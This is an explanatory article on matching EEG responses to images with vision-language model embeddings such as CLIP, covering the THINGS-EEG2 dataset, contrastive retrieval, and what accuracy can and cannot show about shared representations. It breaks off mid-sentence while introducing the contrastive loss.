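# What EEG-to-vision-language alignment shows about a multimodal model's representations

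## EEG, vision-language models and how the two are matched

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at the scalp, which lets neuroscientists follow the brain's response to a picture, a sound or a task from one millisecond to the next. In the last few years, several groups have trained neural networks to turn the EEG of a person looking at a picture into a list of numbers similar to the one an artificial vision model computes from the picture itself. When the two lists are similar enough, a computer can pick the viewed picture from a set of candidates using only the EEG. Most of these vision models are vision-language models, which learned from images together with text.

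### What an EEG recording contains

The voltage comes mainly from pyramidal neurons, cells of the cortex that lie parallel to one another and perpendicular to its surface. *Predicting spiking activity from scalp EEG* describes a broad consensus that input from other cells produces small potentials in these neurons, which add together because the neurons line up. A great many neurons must act together, and *Neural Correlates of Burnout Syndrome Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)* puts the area of cortex required at about 10 square centimetres. EEG is precise to the millisecond in time, but only to centimetres in space because fluid, skull and scalp blur the signal. Many different arrangements of sources inside the head could also produce the same voltages.

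A picture changes this voltage very little. The burnout review gives 1 to 20 microvolts (millionths of a volt) for the response to an event, while *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes* gives 5 to 300 microvolts for EEG in general. The rest of the signal comes from other brain activity, eye movements, muscle tension and interference from mains electricity. In a single trial (one showing of one picture), this noise is much larger than the response.

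Researchers recover the brain's response to a picture by showing it many times, aligning the EEG recordings from each showing to the moment the picture appeared, and averaging them. The result is the event-related potential (ERP), a wave of peaks and troughs locked to the picture's appearance. According to *Single-trial ERP Quantification Using Neural Networks*, this procedure assumes that the brain responds the same way each time and that activity unrelated to the picture is random. The signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of the number of trials, as *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention* notes. If the response measures 5 microvolts and the noise on one trial measures 20, averaging four trials reduces the noise to 10, still twice the response, and averaging 80 reduces it to about 2.2.

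Much of this research relies on THINGS-EEG2, a dataset that Gifford, Dwivedi and colleagues (2022) describe in *A large and rich EEG dataset for modeling human visual object recognition*. They recorded ten people who each saw 16,740 photographs of objects on natural backgrounds. The training set has 1,654 kinds of object with ten pictures each, and each picture was shown four times. The test set has 200 other kinds with one picture each, shown 80 times. Each person completed 82,160 trials in total. After averaging over repeats, the test recordings are much cleaner than the training recordings, by a factor of about 4.5 if noise falls with the square root of the number of repeats.

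To fit in so many trials, Gifford and colleagues showed each picture for 100 milliseconds, with a 100-millisecond gap before the next. The recording for each picture runs until 800 milliseconds after it appeared, so it also includes responses to several later pictures, and the averaged wave peaks every 200 milliseconds. Because the order of the pictures varied, the influence of neighbouring pictures largely averages out over 80 repeats, but much less so over four.

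In the first half second after a picture appears, information about its appearance generally becomes readable in the EEG before information about its meaning. Gifford and colleagues could predict differences between pictures in the EEG from 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and predicted them best at about 110. *Resolving the time course of visual and auditory object categorization* reports information about individual objects from 75 milliseconds and about their categories from 135, and the category information also peaks later. In *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space*, the difference between faces and bodies peaks around 150 milliseconds, whereas the difference between living and lifeless things is stronger after 300. For pictures of people doing things, *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of action-related features underlying action recognition* reports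 effects of simple visual features from about 80 milliseconds and of the action's meaning from about 280. The exact times vary with the pictures and the analysis, but the order is fairly stable.

### Image encoders, CLIP and multimodal assistants

An image encoder is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into numbers. Many current encoders first cut the picture into small squares called patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, then updates all the lists in a series of steps called layers. Each patch's new list depends on the previous lists of all the patches, so information from the whole picture gradually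 mixes. The numbers in early layers mostly reflect local features such as edges and texture. A simple classifier can usually identify the kind of object in the picture from the numbers in later layers.

This sequence has a rough parallel in the brain. When Gifford and colleagues predicted EEG from single layers of image-recognition networks, early layers did better for the first 200 milliseconds of the response, and middle or late layers did better after that.

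A picture's embedding is the list of numbers the model produces at its last layer, or at whichever layer a researcher chooses to read. People can rarely say what any single number in it represents. The useful information is in how embeddings compare with one another. For example, two photographs of strawberries will usually have more similar embeddings than a photograph of a strawberry and one of an antelope.

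Studies of EEG alignment repeatedly use the vision-language model CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its two encoders, one for images and one for text, together on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet, with the task of matching each picture to its caption. Training moved a picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, in a space that both encoders share. Given a picture and a caption, CLIP outputs a list of numbers for each rather than generating text, and a user can calculate how similar the two lists are.

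CLIP's embeddings can hold plenty of information about colour and texture as well as the kinds of things in a picture. Captions mostly name what a picture shows, but CLIP's training rewards any visual feature that helps match images with captions. For example, blue and yellow areas can help match a picture with a caption containing "beach".

A present-day multimodal assistant, which can answer questions about a photograph, has a different structure. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists three typical parts: an image encoder, a projector and a large language model. The projector converts the encoder's output into lists of numbers of the size that the language model uses for words. Gemma 3, for instance, averages its 4,096 patch lists in blocks of sixteen, sends the resulting 256 through a linear projection and places them in the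 prompt. In the common recipe that *LatentLens* (2026) describes, the system trains on captioned pictures by predicting each next piece of the caption from the picture and the text so far, whereas CLIP learns to recognise the right caption.

*MS-Resampler* (2026) notes that CLIP and similar encoders have become the standard image encoders inside multimodal language models. A match between EEG and CLIP's image embeddings may therefore involve a component that some assistants also use, but it does not involve the language model that writes an assistant's answers.

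### Matching EEG to embeddings

In *Visual Decoding and Reconstruction via EEG Embeddings with Guided Diffusion*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) used a now-typical method. They ran each picture through CLIP's image encoder and kept a single embedding of 1,024 numbers, although the encoder also produces a fuller output of 257 lists per picture. Then they trained a second network, the EEG encoder, to turn a stretch of EEG into 1,024 numbers that resemble the embedding of the viewed picture more than those of other pictures. Researchers call this contrastive alignment.

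The image encoder is usually frozen, so training changes only the EEG encoder. This saves computing and also keeps the image encoder from being reshaped to suit the EEG, which would make a good match poor evidence about the original encoder. Some systems, such as *MindAlign* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), freeze the image encoder but train a projection on top of it, so they match the EEG to a transformed version of the model's embedding.

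Researchers test the system on EEG recorded while people viewed pictures that were not used in training. The trained encoder turns this EEG into an embedding, and the system chooses the picture with the most similar embedding from a gallery, which for THINGS-EEG2 is the 200 test pictures. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, and the system of Chen, Liu and colleagues is right about a hundred times as often.

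The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, with each list treated as an arrow. For lists $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where the top is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Take embeddings of only two numbers. The EEG gives (3, 4), the picture of a strawberry has the embedding (4, 3), and the picture of an antelope has (5, 0). All three arrows have length 5. For the strawberry the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and 24 divided by 25 is 0.96. For the antelope it is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15, and 15 divided by 25 is 0.60. The system chooses the strawberry.

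The score doesn't depend on an embedding's length. An embedding of (8, 6) for the strawberry would also score 0.96, because it points the same way as (4, 3). A correct choice from a gallery means only that the right picture scored higher than the others. The strawberry would still have been chosen with a score of just 0.10 if the antelope had scored 0.05.

Li and colleagues also tested accuracy with only parts of the recording. Accuracy rose as they included more of the response and stopped rising at about 500 milliseconds. They also compared electrodes from five regions of the scalp, using one region at a time. The electrodes over the back of the head, above the visual cortex, gave the highest accuracy.

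### Decoding and encoding

All of this is decoding, which predicts the picture, or features of it, from brain activity. Gifford and colleagues instead built encoding models, which predict brain activity from the picture. They passed each picture through an image network, reduced the output of its layers to 1,000 numbers, and used those numbers in linear regressions to predict the voltage at each of 17 electrodes and 100 time points. This took 1,700 regressions for each person and network. The fitted regressions could then produce an artificial EEG response to a picture that the person had not seen in training.

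An encoding model can also identify which picture in a gallery a person saw. Gifford and colleagues predicted the EEG response to every candidate picture and chose the one whose prediction correlated best with the real recording. But a decoder needs only some trace in the EEG that distinguishes the pictures, and it can ignore the rest of the recording. An encoding score measures how much of the recorded response the model's features account for, including the parts a decoder would ignore. A system could therefore identify the pictures almost perfectly even if most of the brain's response had no counterpart in the model.

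### Looking alike and being alike

Neither direction shows which features of the picture account for the match. Low-level features are those a program can compute from the pixels without recognising anything, such as edges, texture, contrast and colour. Semantic content is what the picture shows, regardless of how that thing looks in the picture. The two are correlated in ordinary photographs, since strawberries tend to be red and antelopes tend to have four thin legs.

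Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, separated appearance from category using sets of three pictures, such as a cow, a mug and a mug in the shape of a cow. The cow-shaped mug looks like the cow rather than the plain mug, but it belongs to the same category as the plain mug.

Thirty people viewed nine such sets while Chen, Leys and colleagues recorded their EEG. For most of the time between 80 and 272 milliseconds, a classifier had more trouble telling the lookalike objects, such as a cow-shaped mug, from animals than from ordinary objects. Evidence in the EEG that the lookalikes were objects came later and was weaker. This pattern held even when participants had to judge whether each picture showed a living animal, which they did correctly for 93.4% of the lookalikes. Koenig-Robert, Quek and colleagues (2024),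 in *Movement trajectories as a window into the dynamics of emerging neural representations*, reanalysed the recordings and also found that, for much of the response, whether something looked like an animal predicted the EEG better than whether it was one.

Resemblance to a cow involves overall shape and arguably some recognition of cows, as well as edges and contrast, so it falls between low-level features and semantic content. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, separate the two more cleanly with "visual anagrams", computer-generated images that show, for example, a dog when upright and a boot after a quarter turn. Both views have the same pixels and, apart from orientation, nearly all the same low-level features. People searching for one of these images found it faster when it was animate and the images around it were inanimate, or the reverse. The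 experiment measured behaviour rather than EEG, but it shows that human vision registers animacy even when texture and contrast don't distinguish the images.

Artificial networks don't always group such pictures the way the brain does. Chen, Leys and colleagues describe earlier work with the same cows and mugs, in which image-recognition networks grouped the lookalikes with the ordinary objects, while activity in human visual cortex grouped them with the animals. A set of 200 everyday photographs, each of a different kind of object, would be unlikely to reveal this difference. It might include a cow and a mug, but they would differ in outline, colour and texture as well as in kind, and any of those differences could be enough to pick the right photograph. Matching EEG to a model's embeddings on such a set therefore may not show that the model groups objects as the brain does.

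## What a match could show about the model

If a system picks the right photograph from 200 candidates nine times in ten, the EEG and the model's embeddings clearly have something in common. But people use the phrase "share a representation" for at least four different claims about the brain and the model, and retrieval accuracy directly supports only the weakest of them.

### Four meanings of a shared representation

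The weakest claim is that the EEG and the embedding share some information, so an observer could learn some of the same facts about the picture from either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representations. The most permissive requires only that an internal state depends statistically on something in the world, so a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. To support the claim, a researcher has to predict one side from the other better than chance on recordings not used in training, as in retrieval from a gallery.

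A stronger claim is that the same things are alike in the brain and in the model. If the brain's response to a strawberry is more like its response to a raspberry than its response to an antelope, the model's embedding of the strawberry should also be closer to that of the raspberry. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests this by measuring the similarity of every pair of pictures separately in each system and then comparing the two sets of similarities. Successful retrieval isn't enough to establish the claim, because a trained EEG encoder can rearrange the brain's responses to fit the model even if their original arrangement was quite different.

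People may also mean that both systems compute the same features, such as redness or having four legs. Testing this requires pictures that contain some of the candidate features without the others. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of a decoder that can tell cats from dogs. It might rely on the shape of the ears or the eyes, and to find out which, they suggest testing it on artificial images that contain only some of the distinguishing features.

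The hardest claim to establish is that both systems use these features for the same purpose. Showing this requires changing a system's internal activity and checking that its behaviour changes as expected. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use roughly this standard in *Representation biases*. They count a pattern of activity as a representation only if researchers can reliably decode its content and can change behaviour by changing the pattern. Researchers can alter the activity inside a model, but EEG only records brain activity, so the human evidence has to come from behaviour or brain stimulation.

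Two systems can easily agree in one of these ways and not in another. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input perfectly, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). In the layer just before the output, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. When they compared networks with RSA, this one looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one, which did not look particularly similar even to each other. If brains and vision models also represent easy features more strongly, a high similarity score between them could come mostly from the simplest features, which any visual system would pick up.

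Two theoretical results on whether similar representations imply similar functions appear to conflict, mainly because they define similarity differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can have similar representations but different functions, or the reverse. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, though not the reverse. They call two representations similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar when a perfect decoder could answer a given question equally well from either. Because their theorem concerns what a decoder could do with the information, it doesn't show how the brain or the model uses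 it.

Braun and colleagues show that a network must use representations specific to its task if it has to keep working when noise disturbs its connections. Brains are noisy, so their representations may reveal more about function than those of an arbitrary network would. How far this carries over from small networks to a cortex is unknown.

### The picture as a common cause

The picture is the only link between the brain and the model. A person sees a picture $I$ and produces an EEG response $E$, and the model computes an embedding $Z = g(I)$ from the same picture. Because $I$ fully determines $Z$, the EEG provides no further information about $Z$ once the picture is known, so $E$ and $Z$ are independent given $I$.

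This limits what the two can share. Write $\mathrm{MI}(A;B)$ for the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, which is the amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The information that the EEG carries about the picture and its embedding together splits up in two ways:

$$\mathrm{MI}(E;I,Z)=\mathrm{MI}(E;I)+\mathrm{MI}(E;Z\mid I)=\mathrm{MI}(E;Z)+\mathrm{MI}(E;I\mid Z)$$

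The term $\mathrm{MI}(E;Z\mid I)$ is zero, because the picture already fixes the embedding. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{MI}(E;Z)=\mathrm{MI}(E;I)-\mathrm{MI}(E;I\mid Z)\le \mathrm{MI}(E;I)$$

The data processing inequality is the rule that processing a signal never adds information about its source. The EEG therefore can't share more information with the embedding than it carries about the picture.

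Suppose $g$ gives every picture in the gallery a different vector, as almost any image encoder will. The embedding then identifies the picture, so $\mathrm{MI}(E;I\mid Z)$ is zero as well and $\mathrm{MI}(E;Z)=\mathrm{MI}(E;I)$. Since $\mathrm{MI}(E;I)$ doesn't depend on the model, CLIP, a network with random weights and a list of the pictures' file numbers all share the same amount of information with the EEG. With 200 equally likely pictures, that amount is at most $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits.

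Some models can give much better accuracy than others even if the information is the same, because mutual information measures what an ideal decoder could extract. An EEG encoder falls short of that ideal because it has to learn to predict its target from a limited number of noisy recordings. Almudévar and Ortega account for this with usable information, which is the reduction in uncertainty that a particular class of predictors can achieve. They show that two representations can differ in usable information for a rigid predictor but be equivalent for a more flexible one.

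The effect is large in practice. In *EEG-based Visual Retrieval and Reconstruction*, Wang, Wu and Li (2026) trained the same design of EEG encoder to match different layers of a single CLIP image encoder. Top-1 accuracy on the 200 test pictures was 58.9% for layer 4, 72.8% for layer 12 and 28.6% for layer 32, the last layer. *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 70.75% at an early layer of CLIP to 47.30% at the final one. All these layers share the same amount of information with the EEG, unless a layer gives two of the 200 pictures identical vectors, which is very unlikely.

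Part of the difference comes from how the targets are positioned relative to one another. Wang and colleagues found that a few pictures closely matched many EEG responses, a problem called hubness, and that it was worse in deeper layers. They corrected for it at test time by lowering the scores of pictures that scored highly with many responses, and made a similar adjustment for each EEG response. This raised accuracy from 78.1% to 86.4% for a system that combined three middle layers. They didn't retrain anything, so the gain can hardly mean that CLIP's representations became more like the brain's.

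### Three models with the same information

A small example shows how a change of coordinates can affect accuracy. Model A represents each picture with two numbers. Model B uses the same two numbers but multiplies the second by four. Model C outputs their sum and difference. Each model's output can be calculated exactly from either of the others, so all three contain the same information.

When a person looks at the strawberry, a linear regression trained on Model A predicts (2, 1) from the EEG, which is somewhat off. Regressions trained on the same recordings predict (2, 4) for Model B and (3, 1) for Model C, because a linear regression's predictions transform in the same way as its targets. The last two columns give the cosine similarity between the prediction and each picture.

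| | Strawberry | Antelope | Predicted from EEG | Score for strawberry | Score for antelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Model B | (4, 4) | (1, 4) | (2, 4) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Model C | (5, 3) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The system chooses correctly with Model A and wrongly with Model B, even though the recording and the information are the same. Only the weight of the second number in the cosine has changed. A researcher who ranked the two models by accuracy and concluded that A was closer to the brain would be attributing to vision a difference that comes from scaling.

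Model C is a problem for claims about features. Suppose that Model A's two numbers stand for redness and roundness. Neither of Model C's numbers stands for redness or roundness, yet Model C would get the same scores as Model A for any picture and any recording. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the general problem the "feature fallacy", a term they credit to Diedrichsen. Infinitely many sets of features span the same space, so a good linear fit between a model and a brain is no evidence for the model's particular features. Most regressions on brain data penalize large weights, which narrows the choice of features but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

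### The case for optimism

Retrieval accuracy does provide some information about the model. If every picture in THINGS-EEG2 were assigned a random vector, the common-cause argument implies that these vectors would share as much information with the EEG as CLIP's embeddings do. An EEG encoder might memorise the vectors of the training pictures, but it could not predict those of the 200 test pictures, because a new picture's content is unrelated to its random vector. Accuracy on the test pictures would therefore fall to chance, which is 0.5%.

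Real systems do far better on those pictures, which show kinds of object that were absent from training. An encoder trained on strawberries and chairs can place an antelope correctly only if differences between EEG responses correspond consistently to differences between embeddings, including for objects it wasn't trained on. So the two spaces vary together in some respects. This is a finding about CLIP, because it would be false of a random code.

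The result is more convincing when the encoder is simple, because a simple encoder can't rearrange the EEG data much. *Perceptogram* (Fei, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) used plain linear regression from EEG to CLIP embeddings. The right picture came first for 25.0% of the test pictures and among the first five for 50.0%. The more elaborate systems of 2026 are much more accurate, but the *Perceptogram* result is arguably better evidence of what the two spaces have in common, because it needed only a single matrix.

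A match shows more about the model when the test pictures differ more from the training pictures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish several levels of generalization. A decoder that works on new recordings of the same two pictures shows almost nothing about the neural code, because even the retina responds differently to two different pictures. Success on new pictures of cats and dogs is better evidence that the code separates the two categories. A harder test is to train on one population of images and test on another. The usual THINGS-EEG2 test uses new kinds of object but the same style of photograph, so it supports claims about photographs of that style.

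Unlike the random code, a very simple code can generalise to new objects. An encoder that has learned how the EEG varies with average colour will detect the redness of an object it was not trained on. Generalisation to new objects therefore rules out arbitrary labels, but the match could still depend on colour, texture, outline or meaning. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against treating one model's better-than-chance fit as support for that model, since even a bad model can achieve it, and they recommend comparing several.

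A broader argument for optimism treats the common cause as the explanation for a shared representation rather than an alternative to it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) suggests that networks and brains come to resemble each other because they face the same problem, extracting the structure behind images, sounds and text. On that view, it is unsurprising that two systems with nothing in common except the world organise it alike. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes a more deflationary reading, that alignment is merely a side effect of general representations learned from similar input, and treats the question as open. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that shared representations exist but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict the strong claim that all of them converge.

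These positions differ mainly over how detailed the agreement has to be, and less over the data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), which compared models with human brain activity during scene viewing, supports the view that a small set of coarse dimensions accounts for much of the match. EEG is a coarse measurement, so it is likely to favour such dimensions too. A model and a brain could genuinely agree on the distinction between living and lifeless things, for example, and still differ on nearly every finer distinction.

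### Using the model to interpret the brain

Most researchers in this area take the model's features as known and use them to interpret the EEG, not to learn about the model. Wang and colleagues, for example, conclude from their comparison of layers that scalp EEG carries mid-level visual information best, then ask which electrodes and frequencies contribute to it.

*Perceptogram* is the clearest case. Fei and colleagues represented each response in THINGS-EEG2 as 1,360 numbers, from 17 electrodes at 80 time points. They fitted one linear regression to predict the CLIP embedding from the EEG and another to predict the EEG from the embedding. They then ran the test recordings through both, from EEG to CLIP and back. The output is an EEG pattern with activity unrelated to the embedding filtered out.

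The mathematics shows what the filter keeps. Let $\Sigma_{xy}$ be a table with a row for each EEG measurement and a column for each number in the embedding, where each entry records how strongly the two vary together across the training pictures. $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ are the corresponding tables within the EEG and within the embeddings, each with a small term added to stabilise the fit. The whole loop is then a single matrix:

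$$F=\Sigma_{xy}\,\Sigma_{yy}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{yx}\,\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$$

Fei and colleagues prove that the patterns $F$ can produce are exactly the combinations of the columns of $\Sigma_{xy}$. If the embedding were unrelated to the EEG, $\Sigma_{xy}$ would be all zeros and the loop would return nothing. With real, noisy data, almost every entry is slightly nonzero by chance, so the loop weakens unrelated activity but doesn't remove it.

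The EEG pattern for a property was the average of the filtered responses to pictures with that property. The patterns for animals and food came from CLIP embeddings. Those for texture, hue and brightness came from other image codes, chosen because they preserve simpler properties. Smooth textures and blue hues went with a negative voltage towards the sides of the back of the head, starting at about 100 milliseconds. Animals produced a negative voltage in the same area, but starting at about 180 milliseconds.

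They also swapped short stretches of EEG between two pictures and had an image generator draw the result. When they put parts of the response to a gorilla into the response to a gopher, the generated gopher had darker fur if the swapped 120-millisecond windows were centred between 100 and about 260 milliseconds. A generated cat looked more like food when the windows swapped with a sausage were centred between 240 and 280 milliseconds. These are a few striking pairs, but they fit the usual order, in which the brain processes appearance before meaning.

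Fei and colleagues acknowledge a serious confound. In ordinary photographs, food tends to be textured and warm in colour, while animals tend to be less textured and often stand against green or blue, so a brain response to colour could be mistaken for a response to category. To reduce the problem, they computed the embeddings for the category analysis from greyscale pictures. This removed colour from the model's input, but the participants still saw the food in colour. A greyscale strawberry still has an embedding typical of food, so an EEG response to red can still covary with that embedding.

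The same mathematics would work in the other direction, from CLIP to EEG and back to CLIP. This loop would keep the parts of the embedding that vary with the EEG and weaken the rest, which is more relevant to studying the model. It would have the same confounds, and a missing CLIP feature would be hard to interpret, because the brain might not respond to it or the response might not reach the scalp.

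### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a clean result of this kind would show what information is present in the brain, which may not be the information the brain uses. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the inference that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information.

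One argument for using linear classifiers to study the brain is that if the brain stores information in patterns of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to read those patterns. A neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. On this reasoning, the brain can presumably extract any information that a linear classifier can.

According to Ritchie and colleagues, the last step fails because linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between conditions, including differences the brain never uses. For example, most cells in the visual area MT+ signal the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one brain-imaging study they cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65%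 from MT+. Nor does a failure to decode information show that a brain area lacks it. In monkeys, brain imaging failed to decode face identity from an area where recordings from single neurons showed it clearly. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, raise further conceptual objections to inferring representation from decoding.

The dictum is weaker still for EEG alignment. The brain does not use the voltage on its own scalp, so an EEG encoder can't stand in for a downstream neuron. Many of these encoders are also deep nonlinear networks, and Ritchie and colleagues observe that even supporters of the dictum would reject it for nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain cannot use.

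Linking decoded information to behaviour helps show whether the brain uses it. In a study that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people had to tell shapes apart, and the shape category was decodable from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital cortex. Decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly only in the later area, which suggests that people's answers relied on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues do not think a correlation with behaviour is enough, because information the brain doesn't use may accompany information it does. They want the structure of the activity to predict behaviour through a psychological model. For instance, some studies found that people categorise an object faster when its brain response lies further from the boundary between two categories. Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly ask for evidence that other regions read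 the information out and that it affects what the person does, ideally from experiments that manipulate neural activity directly.

A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. CLIP's embedding may contain the texture of a strawberry's skin while an assistant built on it names the fruit from shape and colour alone. But researchers can investigate this in the model itself, using probes to find the information and interventions to test whether the assistant uses it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that a high alignment score may not be enough evidence that a model and a brain are similar, and calls for rigorous causal tests.

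### What EEG could add to direct inspection

Researchers who have a model's weights can read every value it computes for any picture, without noise and as many times as they like. Reading these values directly is a far better way to find out what the model contains than using EEG.

Researchers can't learn which of the model's distinctions also matter to people by inspecting the model alone. An image encoder might separate photographs by subject, by lighting or by traces of the camera that took them, and all of these distinctions are equally visible in its activity. If human EEG responses also separate pictures in one of these ways, then human vision at least registers the difference. For the reasons Ritchie and colleagues give, this doesn't show that the difference matters to the person. Testing that requires a task in which the distinction affects what people do.

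EEG might also reveal distinctions that a model lacks. Fei and colleagues compared how similar test pictures were to one another in EEG and in CLIP, and found an average correlation of only .22. They suggested that EEG may contain information meaningful to people that CLIP does not capture well, and proposed using EEG as a teaching signal to make vision models more like human vision. But noise in the EEG also lowers the correlation, so .22 can't show how much of the gap is due to CLIP.

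Asking people which pictures look alike would often be a cheaper way to learn which distinctions matter to them. But EEG can also show when a distinction arises, which neither questioning the viewer nor inspecting the model would reveal. A distinction that appears 100 milliseconds after a picture is shown probably has more to do with appearance than one that appears at 300 milliseconds.

So far, timing has not separated the layers of vision models cleanly. *RPA* (2026) tested how well EEG from 100-millisecond windows matched different layers of an image encoder. Every selected layer matched best in a window centred between 110 and 230 milliseconds, most of them at 170. By then the brain's response contains information about both appearance and category, so a peak at that time could reflect either.

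## Training the alignment and reading its accuracy

On THINGS-EEG2, the best systems ranked the viewed picture first among 200 for 16.1% of pictures in 2023 and 94.8% in November 2026. Both figures come from the same recordings of the same ten people, so the whole rise comes from how researchers prepare the EEG, which image features they match it to and how they train the match. Anyone who uses such a figure as evidence about a vision model needs to know how much those choices contribute.

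### From recordings to training examples

Most papers shorten the dataset's name to THINGS-EEG. *Human EEG recordings for 1,854 concepts presented in rapid serial visual presentation* (Grootswagers, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used that name for a different dataset of 50 people and 22,248 pictures, so the name alone doesn't identify the dataset. The EEG accuracies below all come from the ten-person dataset, in which a new picture appeared every 200 milliseconds and people saw each training picture four times and each test picture 80 times. The pseudo-random order avoids a fault of some older datasets, which showed all pictures of one kind together.

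The participants wore a 64-channel cap and watched for an occasional target, which kept their attention on the screen. According to *Neural Visual Decoding via Cognitive guided Adaptive Blurring and Information Constrained Alignment* (2026), the equipment took 1,000 samples a second and measured each voltage relative to an electrode near the front of the head, which left 63 usable channels.

In *Decoding Natural Images from EEG for Object Recognition* (2023), Song, Liu and colleagues built a system called NICE and prepared the recordings much as later papers do. They kept the second of recording after each picture appeared and subtracted each channel's average over the 200 milliseconds before the picture. A new picture appeared every 200 milliseconds, so this baseline contains a response to the previous picture and doesn't measure rest. They then reduced the data to 250 samples a second and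 rescaled the channels according to how their noise varies together, so that noisy channels count for less. Finally, they averaged the recordings from all showings of each picture, which gives 16,540 training examples and 200 test examples per person.

Song and colleagues also tested whether training benefits more from new pictures or from repeats. Accuracy kept rising as they increased the share of training pictures used from a quarter to all of them. Repeating each picture helped up to the third showing, but a fourth made no significant difference. A laboratory with limited recording time should therefore train on many pictures, each shown a few times.

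NICE used all 63 channels. Removing the electrodes over the back of the head lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points from 13.8%. Removing those over the temporal lobes lowered it by 1.9 points, and removing the frontal ones made no significant difference. Data from the first 100 milliseconds contributed almost nothing to accuracy, and data from after 600 milliseconds slightly lowered it.

Later systems usually keep less of the recording. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) uses 250 samples a second from 17 electrodes over the occipital and parietal regions, at the back of the head, following what it describes as established protocols. ReTarget, the system in *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?*, also keeps only the first 500 milliseconds when it trains on one person. Each example then contains 2,125 numbers (17 × 125) instead of 15,750 (63 × 250). This suits retrieval, but a study set up this way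 can't detect a match with activity that occurs later or mainly under the frontal electrodes.

### The EEG encoder and the projection heads

The EEG encoder in NICE slides 40 short filters along the signal from each electrode. Each filter covers 25 samples, or 100 milliseconds, and responds to a particular shape in the wave. The encoder averages the results over overlapping time windows, then applies 40 more filters that each combine all the electrodes. This leaves 40 values at each of 36 time steps, or 1,440 numbers, which a final linear layer maps to a vector the same length as the image embedding.

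Much simpler encoders now do better. One called EEGProject joins all channels and time points into a single list and passes it through a small network with no built-in treatment of time or electrode position. In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained five EEG encoders to match each of eight image encoders. EEGProject averaged 73.1% accuracy, while EEGNet, a widely used convolutional network, averaged 53.8%. ReTarget's developers compared the same two EEG encoders using a single frozen image encoder and got 47.0% with EEGNet and 85.7% with EEGProject. The people, pictures and image features were identical for both, so a laboratory that tried only EEGNet would have found a much weaker match with the same image encoder.

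A projection head is a small trainable layer, often just one matrix, that maps an encoder's output into the space where the system compares EEG with images. NICE has a head only on the EEG side, so the EEG embedding has to match CLIP's unmodified image embedding. Many later systems also put a head on the image side. *UMind* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches two heads to the EEG encoder, one to match the image's embedding and one to match embeddings of text about the image.

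Du and colleagues added an image-side head to a middle layer of a ResNet-50, an older and fairly small image encoder, and accuracy rose from 28.8% to 67.7%. The head can enlarge the directions that the EEG predicts well and shrink the rest, much as rescaling one number changed the winner in the earlier three-model example. So the 67.7% shows that a linear transformation of this layer can match the EEG well, while the 28.8% is closer to a test of how the layer itself arranges pictures. A study that makes claims about the model's similarity structure should report both.

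### The contrastive loss on three pictures

Training usually takes a batch of about 1,000 EEG–picture pairs at a time. Write $B$ for the number of pairs in the batch, $q_i$ for the vector that the EEG side produces for pair $i$, and $v_j$ for the vector that the image side produces for pair $j$, both after any projection heads. The score of EEG response $i$ against picture $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\cos(q_i,v_j)}{\tau}$$

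where $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in cosine count. The usual loss, called symmetric InfoNCE, is

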